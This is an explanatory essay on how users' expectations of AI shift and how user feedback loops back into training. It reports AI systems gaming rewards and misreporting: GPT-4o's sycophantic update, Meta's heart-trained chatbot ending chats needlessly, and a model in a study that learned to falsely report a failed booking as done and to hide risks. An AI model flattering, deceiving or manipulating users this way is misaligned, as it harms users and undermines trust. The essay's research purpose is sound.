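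Copilot's users changed more as a population than they did individually, mainly because newcomers behaved differently. Rejections on Arena could likewise have risen because sceptics replaced early enthusiasts. To check, Chen and colleagues compared the earlier and later votes of each of 24,508 voters who used the site for at least a month. Their rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. When voters judged the same pair again more than a month later, rejections rose by 2.30 points a month, but this figure is less certain because only 1,292 voters did so.

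Later newcomers were also stricter than earlier ones. For each month later that people arrived, their first recorded vote on a given pair was 1.25 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad". They had no earlier recorded votes, so they probably brought this standard from elsewhere. Later arrivals may also have differed in other ways, such as using AI for more demanding work.

The analysis identifies voters by scrambled network addresses. People in an office may share one address, and an internet provider may give an old address to a new customer. If newcomers are stricter, an address that passes from one person to another will look like one person becoming stricter. This probably doesn't explain the whole result. Even if a new person took over every address each month, rejections should rise only about as fast as they do among newcomers, by 1.25 points a month. They rose faster than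 that, but the two figures come from different groups of voters, so the comparison is rough.

Arena's voters also chose to visit a site for comparing AI models. People who use a chatbot now and then for recipes may notice progress less, and their standards may rise more slowly.

### Did better AI make voters stricter?

The votes fit the natural explanation, that people got used to better AI and began to expect more, but they don't prove it. The average strength of the models on Arena rose almost in a straight line over time, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the votes equally well. The log also doesn't record which other AI products people used.

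Because the site chooses which models a voter sees, Chen and colleagues could test whether people became harsher just after seeing a strong model. People did not become harsher, and in one version of the analysis they became slightly milder. Chen and colleagues had predicted no effect, because one more example should hardly move a reference level that people have built up over months. That reasoning is reasonable, but the result would be the same if better AI had no effect on people's standards at all.

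The evidence from new model arrivals is similarly unclear. Five times during the period, a model appeared on Arena with a higher rating than any before it. Rejections of frozen pairs fell by 1.3 points when a new GPT-4 Turbo arrived in April 2024, but rose by 5.0 points when GPT-4o arrived in May. At two other arrivals the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the fifth coincided with the busy final week. These are the dates models reached Arena, though, and people may have started using them earlier, later or not at all.

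Chen and colleagues suggest an experiment to test whether better AI raises users' standards. Some people would work with a stronger model and others with a weaker one, and then all of them would rate the same saved answers. If better AI does raise standards, the people who had the stronger model should reject more of those answers.

Standards could also have levelled off or risen further since August 2024, when the log ends. Ratings can become more lenient over time. Chen and colleagues cite research on an online labour market where average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching rise in the quality of the work.

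### How a rival's launch can change the verdict on an unchanged product

Suppose, then, that experience of better AI does raise people's thresholds. The threshold model can show what this would do to the hypothetical writing assistant from the first section. Its answers vary in quality, and we can assume that they follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If users reject 17.1 per cent of them, as Arena's voters did, the threshold is 0.95 standard deviations below the average answer. (A standard deviation measures how widely the answers vary, and about two-thirds of them are within one standard deviation of the average.)

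A rival then launches a better assistant. People try it, and their threshold rises by 0.3 standard deviations, to 0.65 below the average answer.

| | Rise in threshold | Improvement in the assistant | Answers users reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rival's launch | 0 | 0 | 17.1% |
| After it, with the assistant unchanged | 0.3 | 0 | 25.8% |
| After it, with half as much improvement | 0.3 | 0.15 | 21.2% |
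| After it, with equal improvement | 0.3 | 0.3 | 17.1% |

Rejections rise by half, although the assistant's answers have not changed. At the rates Chen and colleagues found on Arena, a rise of this size would take five to eight months.

The last two rows may be even more frustrating for the team. If the team improves the assistant as much as standards have risen, the rejection rate only returns to 17.1 per cent, and the work looks pointless on a chart of ratings over time. If the team improves it by half that much, users reject more answers than before, even though the answers are better.

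The decline might also be gradual, even after a sudden launch. If 40 per cent of the assistant's users have tried the rival after a month, and only their thresholds have risen, the overall rejection rate will be 20.6 per cent. It will approach 25.8 per cent as more users try the rival. By then the launch may be months in the past, and the team may not connect it with the rise in rejections. Gradual uptake could also explain why rejections on Arena climbed steadily instead of jumping at each new arrival.

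On the bell curve, the same rise in standards that would lift a good product's rejections from 5 to 8.9 per cent would lift a bad product's from 40 to 51.9 per cent. The curve is only a rough guide. Based on it, rejections should have risen somewhat faster for Arena's weaker pairs, but they rose by 1.63 percentage points a month for the weakest third and 1.75 for the strongest.

A rival can raise people's standards directly only if they use it. Awan, Munaf and Noor surveyed AI users in late 2025 for *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). Of the 170 who gave complete answers about the assistants they used, 82.4 per cent had used at least two in the past six months, and the average was 2.8. The researchers recruited mainly from technology forums, so the figures for the general public are probably lower.

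The survey also suggests that earlier experience affects how people judge a product. ChatGPT averaged 4.16 out of 5 for satisfaction among the 100 users who had started with it, but 2.82 among the 39 who had started with another assistant. Awan and colleagues think the second group's expectations came from a competitor. They may be right, but people who start elsewhere may instead want something that ChatGPT does badly. Some people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may also have stopped using it before the survey, which would raise the first group's average.

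Chen and colleagues suggest that the effect of rivals should depend on how easily people can replace one product with another and how visible the progress is. By that reasoning, a rival's launch should harm a general chatbot more than a specialised tool whose users have never seen an alternative. They also predict that ratings of unchanged products will fall fastest in the fields that improve fastest, which researchers could test with ratings of cameras or phones.

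From the team's point of view, the extra rejections are real. Users are less satisfied and may leave, whether or not the assistant has changed. But a team that doesn't realise standards have risen may search for a bug in its latest release, or undo a change that was actually an improvement. (A later section explains how a frozen model can help to separate rising standards from a decline in the product.)

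### What people are told about a model

Companies also set expectations through their advertising. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by misleading some participants about which model they were using. Each of the 162 participants saw a page introducing a GPT or Claude model, with its release year and its scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third then used that model, another third used a weaker one than the page described, and the rest used a stronger one.

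Before they started, participants rated the model's intelligence from 1 to 7. The oversold group gave it 5.46 on average and the undersold group 4.79. Everyone then worked with the model on three tasks: recreating a picture, writing a message to apply for a sales job, and inventing funny phrases to fit sets of initials. Afterwards the oversold group lowered its ratings and the undersold group raised them, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

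People who actually used stronger models got higher grades from GPT-5 for their finished work. What they had been told about the model made no clear difference to the grades, although the study could have missed a small effect. The grades were also imprecise. Their correlation with human ratings was only about 0.3, which was roughly how well the human raters agreed with one another.

The groups also worked differently, mostly on the third task. The undersold group wrote longer messages and treated the model more like a partner. The oversold group sent more messages, but these were shorter and more often simple commands, and the work they submitted was about twice as close to the model's wording. Morabito and colleagues attribute this to what people had been told, but the groups also used different models. A model can only be oversold if a better one exists, so two-thirds of the oversold group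 had the weakest model in its family, while two-thirds of the undersold group had the strongest. Some of the oversold group's extra messages may have been attempts to get a decent answer from a weak model.

Higher expectations went with higher ratings in this experiment, whereas on Arena, rising standards went with more rejections. These results need not conflict, because the expectations were of different kinds. Morabito and colleagues raised people's opinion of one model, which made it seem better. Experience of better AI in general would raise the standard for every model without making any one of them seem better. A company's advertising can therefore improve the ratings of its own product, at least for a while, whereas a rival's launch can only lower them.

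Advertising can also backfire, because people lowered their ratings most when the description had exaggerated most. Whether the model met participants' expectations predicted how their opinion of it changed, but the quality of their work did not. The link between expectations and opinion is partly unsurprising, since someone who has just said that a model fell short is likely to rate it lower a few minutes later.

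Morabito and colleagues argue that public leaderboards based on people's preferences partly measure expectations. This objection applies less to Arena, which hides the models' names until people have voted, than to ratings of named products. It applies directly to the thumbs-up button in an ordinary chatbot, where users know which model they are using and have probably read about it.

Even a star rating may affect people's judgement. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) offered people a choice between a model with five stars for performance and one with three. Both were secretly GPT-4o mini. Few people chose the three-star model until labels showed that it used less energy, after which 39 per cent did. Median satisfaction was 5.33 among people who chose the three-star model and 6.00 among those who chose the five-star one. The rating may not explain this difference,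 because participants picked their own model and people who care about energy use may also be more critical of AI. The two groups' prompts didn't clearly differ, though the study was too small to detect modest differences.

False labels don't always change ratings. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) gave 28 people an ordinary computer mouse and told them in some rounds that AI was helping to steer it. Participants expected to do better in those rounds, but they clicked no faster or more accurately and rated the mouse no easier to use. The study was too small to rule out a slight effect. A label would plausibly matter less for a mouse than for a chatbot, because people can see at once whether they have hit a target, but it's much harder to tell whether an email is as good as it could be.

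### Habits from older tools

People also bring expectations from other tools to chatbots. Functional fixedness is the tendency to see only an object's usual purpose. In the classic experiment, people trying to put up a candle fail to notice that a box of tacks could hold it, because they see the box only as a container for the tacks. In *Trapped by Expectations*, Liu, Karimnazarov and White (2025) looked for a similar effect in 450 people who used ChatGPT to help with a decision, such as how to rank three kinds of home insulation. Participants first reported how often they used chatbots, search engines and voice assistants such as Alexa.

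Liu and colleagues found that frequent users of search engines spent longer on their prompts and changed them less from one to the next, much as people adjust a search by changing a word or two. Between the third and fourth prompts, the typical similarity score was 0.30 for people who searched daily and 0.15 for those who rarely did. The pattern was reversed for experience with ChatGPT, with typical scores of 0.23 for daily users and 0.33 for people who had rarely or never used it.

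Frequent users of voice assistants wrote more command-like prompts with fewer hedging words. Liu and colleagues also describe these users as less willing to vary their prompts, but on average overall, these users' prompts were, if anything, slightly less alike than other people's.

People's past use of search engines and voice assistants was only weakly related to what they expected ChatGPT to do. Frequent searchers were less likely to expect it to summarise information well, and frequent users of voice assistants were less likely to expect good tutorials or help with decisions. These correlations were all about 0.1, so each habit accounts for about 1 per cent of the differences in what people expected. The figures for past use are also uncertain, because the paper gives the share of participants who used a search engine at least weekly as 58 per cent in one place and 85 per cent in another.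 Participants chose for themselves whether to use Google or Alexa, so the differences may come from age, education or occupation.

Participants also rated each answer as they received it. After an answer that fell short of their expectations, they wrote longer prompts with a wider range of words. If disappointment causes this, rising standards would lead people to send longer and more detailed requests, changing a model's inputs as well as its ratings. But Liu and colleagues compared prompts across all participants instead of comparing each person's prompts with one another, so people who write long prompts may simply be harder to please.

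## What happens when users' reactions and writing become training data?

Companies often use reinforcement learning to train a model on users' ratings. The model writes answers to a prompt, software gives each answer a rating, called a reward, and the model's parameters are adjusted to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

A reward usually combines several signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. Users never see most of the answers a model writes in training, so engineers can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict from past reactions whether users would give a new answer a thumbs-up. A company can also use reactions to pick out good answers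 for the model to imitate, or reuse users' messages as training prompts.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it noticeably more sycophantic. A sycophantic model tends to please or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

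By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it started to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two explanations. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the longer one, from 2 May, it said the update had combined several changes, including changes to memory and to the use of user feedback. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

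An invented example shows how this could happen. A user announces a plan to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant. The primary signal scores a candid answer 8 out of 10 and a flattering one 6, while predicted user approval is 4 for the candid answer and 9 for the flattering one. If approval makes up 10 per cent of the reward, the candid answer scores 7.6 and the flattering one 6.3. At 20 per cent, the candid answer is still ahead, by 7.2 to 6.6. At 30 per cent, the flattering answer is ahead, by 6.9 to 6.8. Three increases of 10 percentage points in approval's weight would each look harmless, but together they would reverse the model's behaviour.

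Before launch, OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on stored prompts, looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were not explicitly testing for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no other launch test for it. The company weighed the testers' doubts against the favourable results and launched the update.

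The A/B test was a weak check on this update because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-ups, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model to get them. A model trained this way should do well on the test whether or not its answers have improved.

OpenAI's statements that it had added the thumbs reward, had no launch test for sycophancy and had overruled its testers are fairly reliable, because they describe its own actions. Its explanation of the cause is more tentative. Its "early assessment" was that each change "may have played a part", and it said user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Neither account gives figures or reports that OpenAI retrained the model without the thumbs reward, a test that would have shown how much that reward mattered.

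The case isn't evidence of a complete feedback loop either. If OpenAI is right, users' reactions changed the model, but nothing in its accounts shows that an earlier model had changed what users gave a thumbs-up to. (OpenAI did remark that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which a later section discusses.)

### What a heart means

Meta has tested the effect of a user reward more directly. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart, called a Love reaction, to any message, and do so for about one message in 1,000. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these hearts. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight of this reward. All three were also rewarded for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). They then randomly assigned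 real users to the versions.

| | No Love reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions per million messages | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Training the chatbot with the Love reward led people to give more hearts. The chatbot became more cheerful, but it also began to end conversations for no reason. In one case it said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained with the Love reward asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without it. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one in the training data. Users may have meant the heart as thanks, but the training rewarded the chatbot for producing more messages of the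 same kind. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means earning a higher reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage.

The paper's summary reports a 28 per cent rise in hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". That description is too favourable, since the version with that rise lost 16 per cent of its helpfulness score. The version with a weight of 0.1 is a better example of a reasonable balance.

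Another team at Meta had similar problems with the thumbs-up. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes chatbots with invented personalities on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between July 2024 and April 2025, Meta released eight successive versions, using conversations with real users to help train new ones. Seven of the eight increased people's use of the product in week-long A/B tests, by up to 19.4 per cent on one measure. But users seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even when it led to a better answer later, and they often gave one at the end of a chat, when the bot was thanking them or wishing them good night. A reward model trained on these reactions favoured long answers and flattery. The team eventually used thumbs-ups only to help choose examples for the model to imitate, and based its main reward on the judgements of trained annotators.

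A model can also pick up habits that its training doesn't reward. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the chatbot's answers before the reward model scored them, so using emojis couldn't raise the score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attributed the rise to the logged conversations used as prompts, because a language model tends to copy the style of earlier messages in a conversation. Those logs include messages from an earlier version of the chatbot, so they can pass that version's habits on to the next.

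These logs also went out of date quickly. A reward model trained on annotators' choices up to September 2024 predicted 72.5 per cent of the choices in that month's batch but only 57.2 per cent in October's, when guessing would have scored 50 per cent. In a separate A/B test, active users engaged 10.6 per cent more with a chatbot trained on conversations with the latest version than with one trained on conversations with older versions. The bot, the product's features and the users may all have changed in the meantime, and the figures don't separate the effects of these changes.

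### If the model can change what people like

A company can misread what a user's heart reaction means. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a problem that would remain even if the company could measure users' preferences perfectly. If an AI system can change what people like, "give users what they like" could mean what they liked before they used the system, what they like now, or what they will like once the system has influenced them.

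In one of their examples, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and would rate the first one −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates every later one +100. The total is −100 after one round, 0 after two and +100 after three. If the system tries to maximise Bob's ratings over three or more rounds, it will therefore convert him. He ends up truly satisfied with a result that would have horrified him at the start.

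Using Bob's original preferences throughout would protect him, but it fails in other cases. Suppose a therapy chatbot learns what a client wants at the first session, and he wants support for an unhealthy way of thinking. If the bot sticks to that goal, it will go on encouraging the habit even if he would have come to question it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight goals that a system could pursue, and find a weakness in each:

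| Whose judgement the system tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | It can pay to turn users into people who are easier to please |
| The user's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The user's at the start | Views that the user would have outgrown become fixed |
| The user's as it would have developed without AI | The system can't help users develop better judgement than that |
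| The user's at each moment, with no influence allowed | The system may be unable to do much at all |
| The user's immediate reaction only | Clickbait still pays |
| One set of preferences that the designers pick | Somebody has to decide which preferences are right |
| Every version of the user, none of whom may end up worse off than without AI | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

In their view, ordinary training on human feedback is closest to the second row, because people judge an answer after reading it. So an answer that wins the reader over by flattery or false confidence counts as a success.

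This problem arises only when different versions of a user disagree about what the system should do. Someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet formula wants it to work, and so will every later version of them. The problem is greater with politics, companionship and personal advice. User signals may also have a strong effect in these areas, since the Love reward increased hearts most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

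Carroll and colleagues reply that parents, teachers and friends influence people all the time, and mostly do so acceptably without a theory of which version of a person should have the final say. They suggest that an AI system might likewise be acceptable without being optimal by any definition. That seems right, but a friend can notice that something has gone wrong and stop, while a system trained to maximise a fixed reward has no such check unless its makers add one.

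After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with clickbait, which people enjoy at first and later resent. It would make Bob's case worse, because converting him increases a system's reward only when that reward is counted over a long enough period.

### Does training on reactions teach a model to influence people?

The clearest evidence that training on user feedback can teach a model to manipulate users comes from simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave it positive or negative feedback, and the researchers trained Llama on this feedback over several rounds.

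In one setting, a ticket-booking tool failed, and users reacted badly when told about the error. The model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In another, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience in the simulation and gave higher ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more simulated users then chose the harmful action. In this case the training did reward influencing users, although Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up is unrealistic.

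They also tested what happens if only a few people reward bad behaviour. When 2 per cent of the users in a therapy setting approved of harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to those users and to give everybody else sensible advice. An average rating across all users would hardly reveal this. However, the researchers had included hints in the users' descriptions, such as that a user was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, so the vulnerable users were probably easier to identify than real ones would be. Removing problematic conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation.

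Users sometimes approve of answers that may be bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could lead people to believe false things, or to hand over personal judgements and decisions in ways that didn't reflect their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which could distort someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe problems of this sort got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

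Some users in the study sent relatives or partners messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". If one of them had given the draft a thumbs-up when it appeared, that rating would have stayed in the data as approval even after they regretted sending the message. Among rated conversations, the share with problems seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but different people may have been leaving ratings.

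The feedback loop is complete only if agreeable answers also change what people want from an assistant, and there is some evidence that they do. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises an experimental paper by Cheng and colleagues (Science, 2026), which found that sycophantic answers increased people's trust in the AI, preference for it and dependence on it. The sycophantic answers also made people less willing to repair a quarrel with someone else.

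Some evidence supports both halves of the loop. Rewards based on approval can make a model more agreeable, and agreeable answers can make people favour an agreeable model. Nobody has yet followed the same users through both halves. Even the first half needs better evidence, since *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes earlier findings about the effect of preference training on sycophancy as mostly observational. Meta could have checked whether its chatbot changed users' taste by adding the test that Chen and colleagues suggested for detecting rising standards, in which people accustomed to different models rate the same saved answers.

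### Biases that people learn from AI

People also affect future models through what they write and decide away from the chatbot. This effect is slower, because a model first has to change how people think or express themselves, and the results then have to be included in training data.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) reproduced much of this process in the laboratory. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it answered "sad" for 65 per cent of new groups.

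The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent, matching the true average only 63 per cent of the time. If the answers had nothing to do with the faces and 53 per cent of them were "sad", the best way to predict them would be to say "sad" every time. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on random answers with this slight bias, it did that. When they trained it on nearly perfect answers with the same bias, it reproduced the bias without increasing it.

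Next, new participants did the task, but after giving their own answer they saw another one. Some saw the network's answers and some saw other people's, and the researchers misled half of the participants about the source.

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | "Sad" answers in the first block | In the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| Network | A person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
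| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | A person | No clear change: 51.5% on average, 50.6% before | |

The figures are for participants' first answers, given before they saw anybody else's, so participants had learned to see the faces as sadder and weren't just copying. The effect was largest when the answers came from the AI and participants knew it, which suggests that both the AI's stronger bias and the label "AI" contributed.

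People can also become more accurate in the same way. In a second task, participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. Their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5 after they worked with an algorithm that was always correct. An algorithm that guessed about 25 points too high raised their estimates by about two points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two algorithms had equal effects relative to where participants started.

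Glickman and Sharot also tested a product in real use, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they prompted it for pictures of financial managers, 85 per cent of the results showed white men. Participants chose, from six faces, the person most likely to be a financial manager. They picked a white man 32 per cent of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38 per cent of the time afterwards. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28 to 27 per cent.

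These experiments are well designed, but nobody trained a second network on the answers of people who had learned from the first, so we don't know whether the bias would keep growing or level off. The researchers also didn't test how long the effects last, and a habit picked up in an hour of judging faces may be gone by the next day.

### Chatbot words in human speech

Evidence from outside the laboratory is strongest for vocabulary. Early versions of ChatGPT used words such as "delve", "meticulous" and "showcase" unusually often. "Delve" soon became more common in scientific abstracts, but scientists may just have pasted in ChatGPT's text. Pasting is a less likely explanation for a change in how people talk.

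*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examines whether ChatGPT has changed how people speak in podcasts. A revised version covers 824,634 English-language episodes up to April 2026, which the researchers screened to exclude scripted speech. To estimate how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT, they compared it with a group of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, weighted so that their combined use matched that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

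Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in 44 per cent more science and technology podcast episodes than the comparison predicted (margin of error 22 to 63 per cent). The rise was about 30 per cent in education and business podcasts, and sports podcasts showed no rise. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, and the increase was clear for 13 of them.

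"Delve" then became less common, and by early 2026 it was 15 per cent below the predicted level in science and technology podcasts and 35 per cent below it in a sample from all categories. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI writing. If so, the loop reversed its own effect. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed common.

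The podcasts can't show whether speakers got these words from a chatbot or from other people who had used one. An experiment tested direct learning by having 496 participants play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that secretly stuck to one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent of the time, and only 15 people had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. One short session can't show whether people keep using the words for months, but the podcasts suggest that they keep using some of them.

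### When the changed text comes back

Developers train language models on huge collections of text, much of it from the internet. As AI generates more of that text, new models learn more from the output of older ones. Researchers worry that this could cause model collapse, in which successive models produce less and less varied output.

When a model trains on text written by an earlier model, rare words and ideas are the first to disappear. Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 of the words a model writes, and the next model trains on a sample of 1,000 words. There is a 37 per cent chance that the sample won't contain the word. If it doesn't, the new model never learns the word and can't pass it on. Real training sets are vastly larger, but some words and ideas are rare enough to be missing even from those.

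A common reply is that developers can limit the damage by mixing in original human text, which reintroduces what models drop and dilutes what they overuse. In an invented example, a certain word appears 1.5 times as often in each new model's output as in its training text. If each model trains only on the previous model's output, the word becomes 50 per cent more common with every generation. If half of the training text comes from the previous model and half from people whose use of the word never changes, its frequency in model output levels off at three times the human rate.

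Yakura and colleagues point out a weakness in this reply, which is that people's habits change. Suppose the people in the example move a fifth of the way from their original rate towards the model's. They end up using the word twice as often as before, and the model uses it six times as often as people originally did. Human text still prevents runaway growth, but the word settles at twice the level it would have reached if people's habits had stayed the same, both in the model's writing and in the human half of its data. Text from before 2022 would avoid this effect, but it contains no information about anything that has happened since.

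Nobody has observed the whole of this slower route in deployed systems. Products such as ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion have used some words unusually often or shown biases, and the podcasts are good evidence that people pick up a deployed model's words. So far, only laboratory experiments show people picking up an AI's errors of judgement. Neither setting has shown the return step, in which people's altered words or judgements make a later model more skewed. With "delve", the skew reversed instead of growing. When editing text, later GPT models used the word less often than people do, which Yakura and colleagues attribute to OpenAI reacting to the attention it had received.

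## What happens when a familiar model is changed or withdrawn?

People who use a model for months learn which questions it answers well, how to word requests and when to check its answers. Researchers call this understanding of what a system does well and badly a mental model. Some people also build routines around a particular version or grow fond of it. Because users' habits fit the old version, an update may suit those habits worse even if the new model is better.

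### How a more accurate model can make a team worse

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will return to hospital. The program is right 95 per cent of the time, and over a year the doctor learns to trust it on elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98 per cent, but the new version makes errors on elderly patients, and the doctor doesn't know to check its predictions for them.

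Bansal and colleagues had online workers play a game in which an AI judged whether boxes were defective. Workers could accept the AI's answer, which earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 if it was wrong. They could also get the correct answer from a perfect tool, which earned them nothing. The AI judged 80 per cent of the boxes correctly, so a worker who accepted every answer would break even. Its errors followed a rule (for example, it might be wrong about every blue square), and workers could make money by learning the rule.

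Suppose, with the same payments, that 20 of every 100 boxes are blue squares and the AI is wrong about exactly those. A worker who knows this accepts its answers on the other 80. An update then raises the AI's accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent. If the update is compatible, the AI makes 15 errors, all on blue squares. If it is incompatible, the AI is right about every blue square but wrong about 15 red circles that it used to get right.

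| | Answers the worker accepts | Wrong answers among them | Earnings per 100 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| Compatible update, old habits | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| Incompatible update, old habits | 80 | 15 | $0.20 |
| Either update, once the worker has learned the new rule | 85 | 0 | $3.40 |

If the worker keeps their old habits, they gain nothing from the AI's improvement on blue squares, because they still use the tool for those. Each new error on a red circle costs them 20 cents, because they lose the 4 cents they used to earn and pay the 16-cent penalty.

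In the real game, the AI's accuracy rose from 80 to 85 per cent halfway through 150 boxes. Workers whose AI began making errors in new places did worse than workers who got no update, while those who got a compatible update did better. The heavy penalty, which Bansal and colleagues chose to resemble high-stakes work, makes this result more likely. The game may also have been too short to show the benefits of an incompatible update. If the worker in the example takes 20 boxes to learn the new rule, they lose about 60 cents and need 300 more boxes to earn it back, but the game ended 75 boxes after the update.

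Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right. In the example, this score is 100 per cent for the compatible update and 81 per cent for the other. They also calculated the score for programs trained on real records, replacing a version trained on 200 examples with one trained on 5,000. One program, which predicted deaths in hospital, improved overall but had a compatibility score of only 40 per cent. Penalising new errors during training raised compatibility, with little loss of performance at first but more as compatibility rose further.

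Updating a language model can also turn right answers into wrong ones. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls this a "negative flip". *MUSCLE* (2024) found that more than 60 per cent of answers flipped in the worst cases, and that flips were more common when the new model was only slightly better overall. Those tests covered older models, such as Llama 1 and Llama 2, and in tasks like summarising, even a small drop in score could count as a flip.

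### When users can't tell what has changed

A worker who knew that red circles were the new weak spot could adjust at once, but users of real systems seldom get such clear information. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) uses the term "update opacity" for cases in which even experts can't say why a new version gives a different answer from the old one. For example, a doctor might enter the same symptoms for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and get two different diagnoses. The second may be better, but an update that improves accuracy overall can still make particular answers worse. A tired doctor may accept the new diagnosis just because it comes from the newer version.

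One objection is that human experts change their minds too, often without telling anyone. Hatherley replies that a doctor can ask a colleague to explain the change, and that a colleague affects far fewer decisions than a widely used program does.

Hatherley considers several remedies and finds problems with each. Most explanation tools describe only the current version. A tool that compared two versions would give an approximate account, which might make users overconfident. Developers could publish a card with every update, but it would probably be too general to help with a particular patient. Compatibility scores require agreement about which answers are right, and medicine has no agreed test for some conditions, such as sepsis. Hatherley's argument that opacity slows relearning is plausible, but it is inferred from Bansal and colleagues' work, without a test of whether users recover faster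 when told what has changed.

Sometimes the developer doesn't fully know what has changed either. In August 2024, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*, users tended to prefer. OpenAI said it would like to explain exactly how the answers differed, but that how to measure and describe such changes was still a research problem.

### Several models under one name

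The same notes list many updates to GPT-4o that kept its name. An update in January 2025 made it use more emojis, and one in March made it use fewer. The sycophantic update followed in April and lasted only a few days.

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou documented the 2023 changes to ChatGPT's model mentioned earlier by giving the same tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some results improved and others got worse, though not always because the model had lost ability. GPT-4, for example, had started adding formatting marks around its code, so the code no longer ran without editing. That would still have caused problems for anyone who had been pasting the code straight into a program.

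In a more recent case, on 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 spent reasoning on two of its settings. It also mistakenly reduced the reasoning time on a third setting, Extended, and didn't restore it until 4 February. A user who complained during those weeks that the model was reasoning less on Extended would have been right.

Hidden changes to models could explain many complaints about ordinary products, because users often see only a name that stays the same when the model changes. They can't easily explain the harsher votes on Chatbot Arena, because the analysis of those votes used only models that stayed unchanged.

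### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

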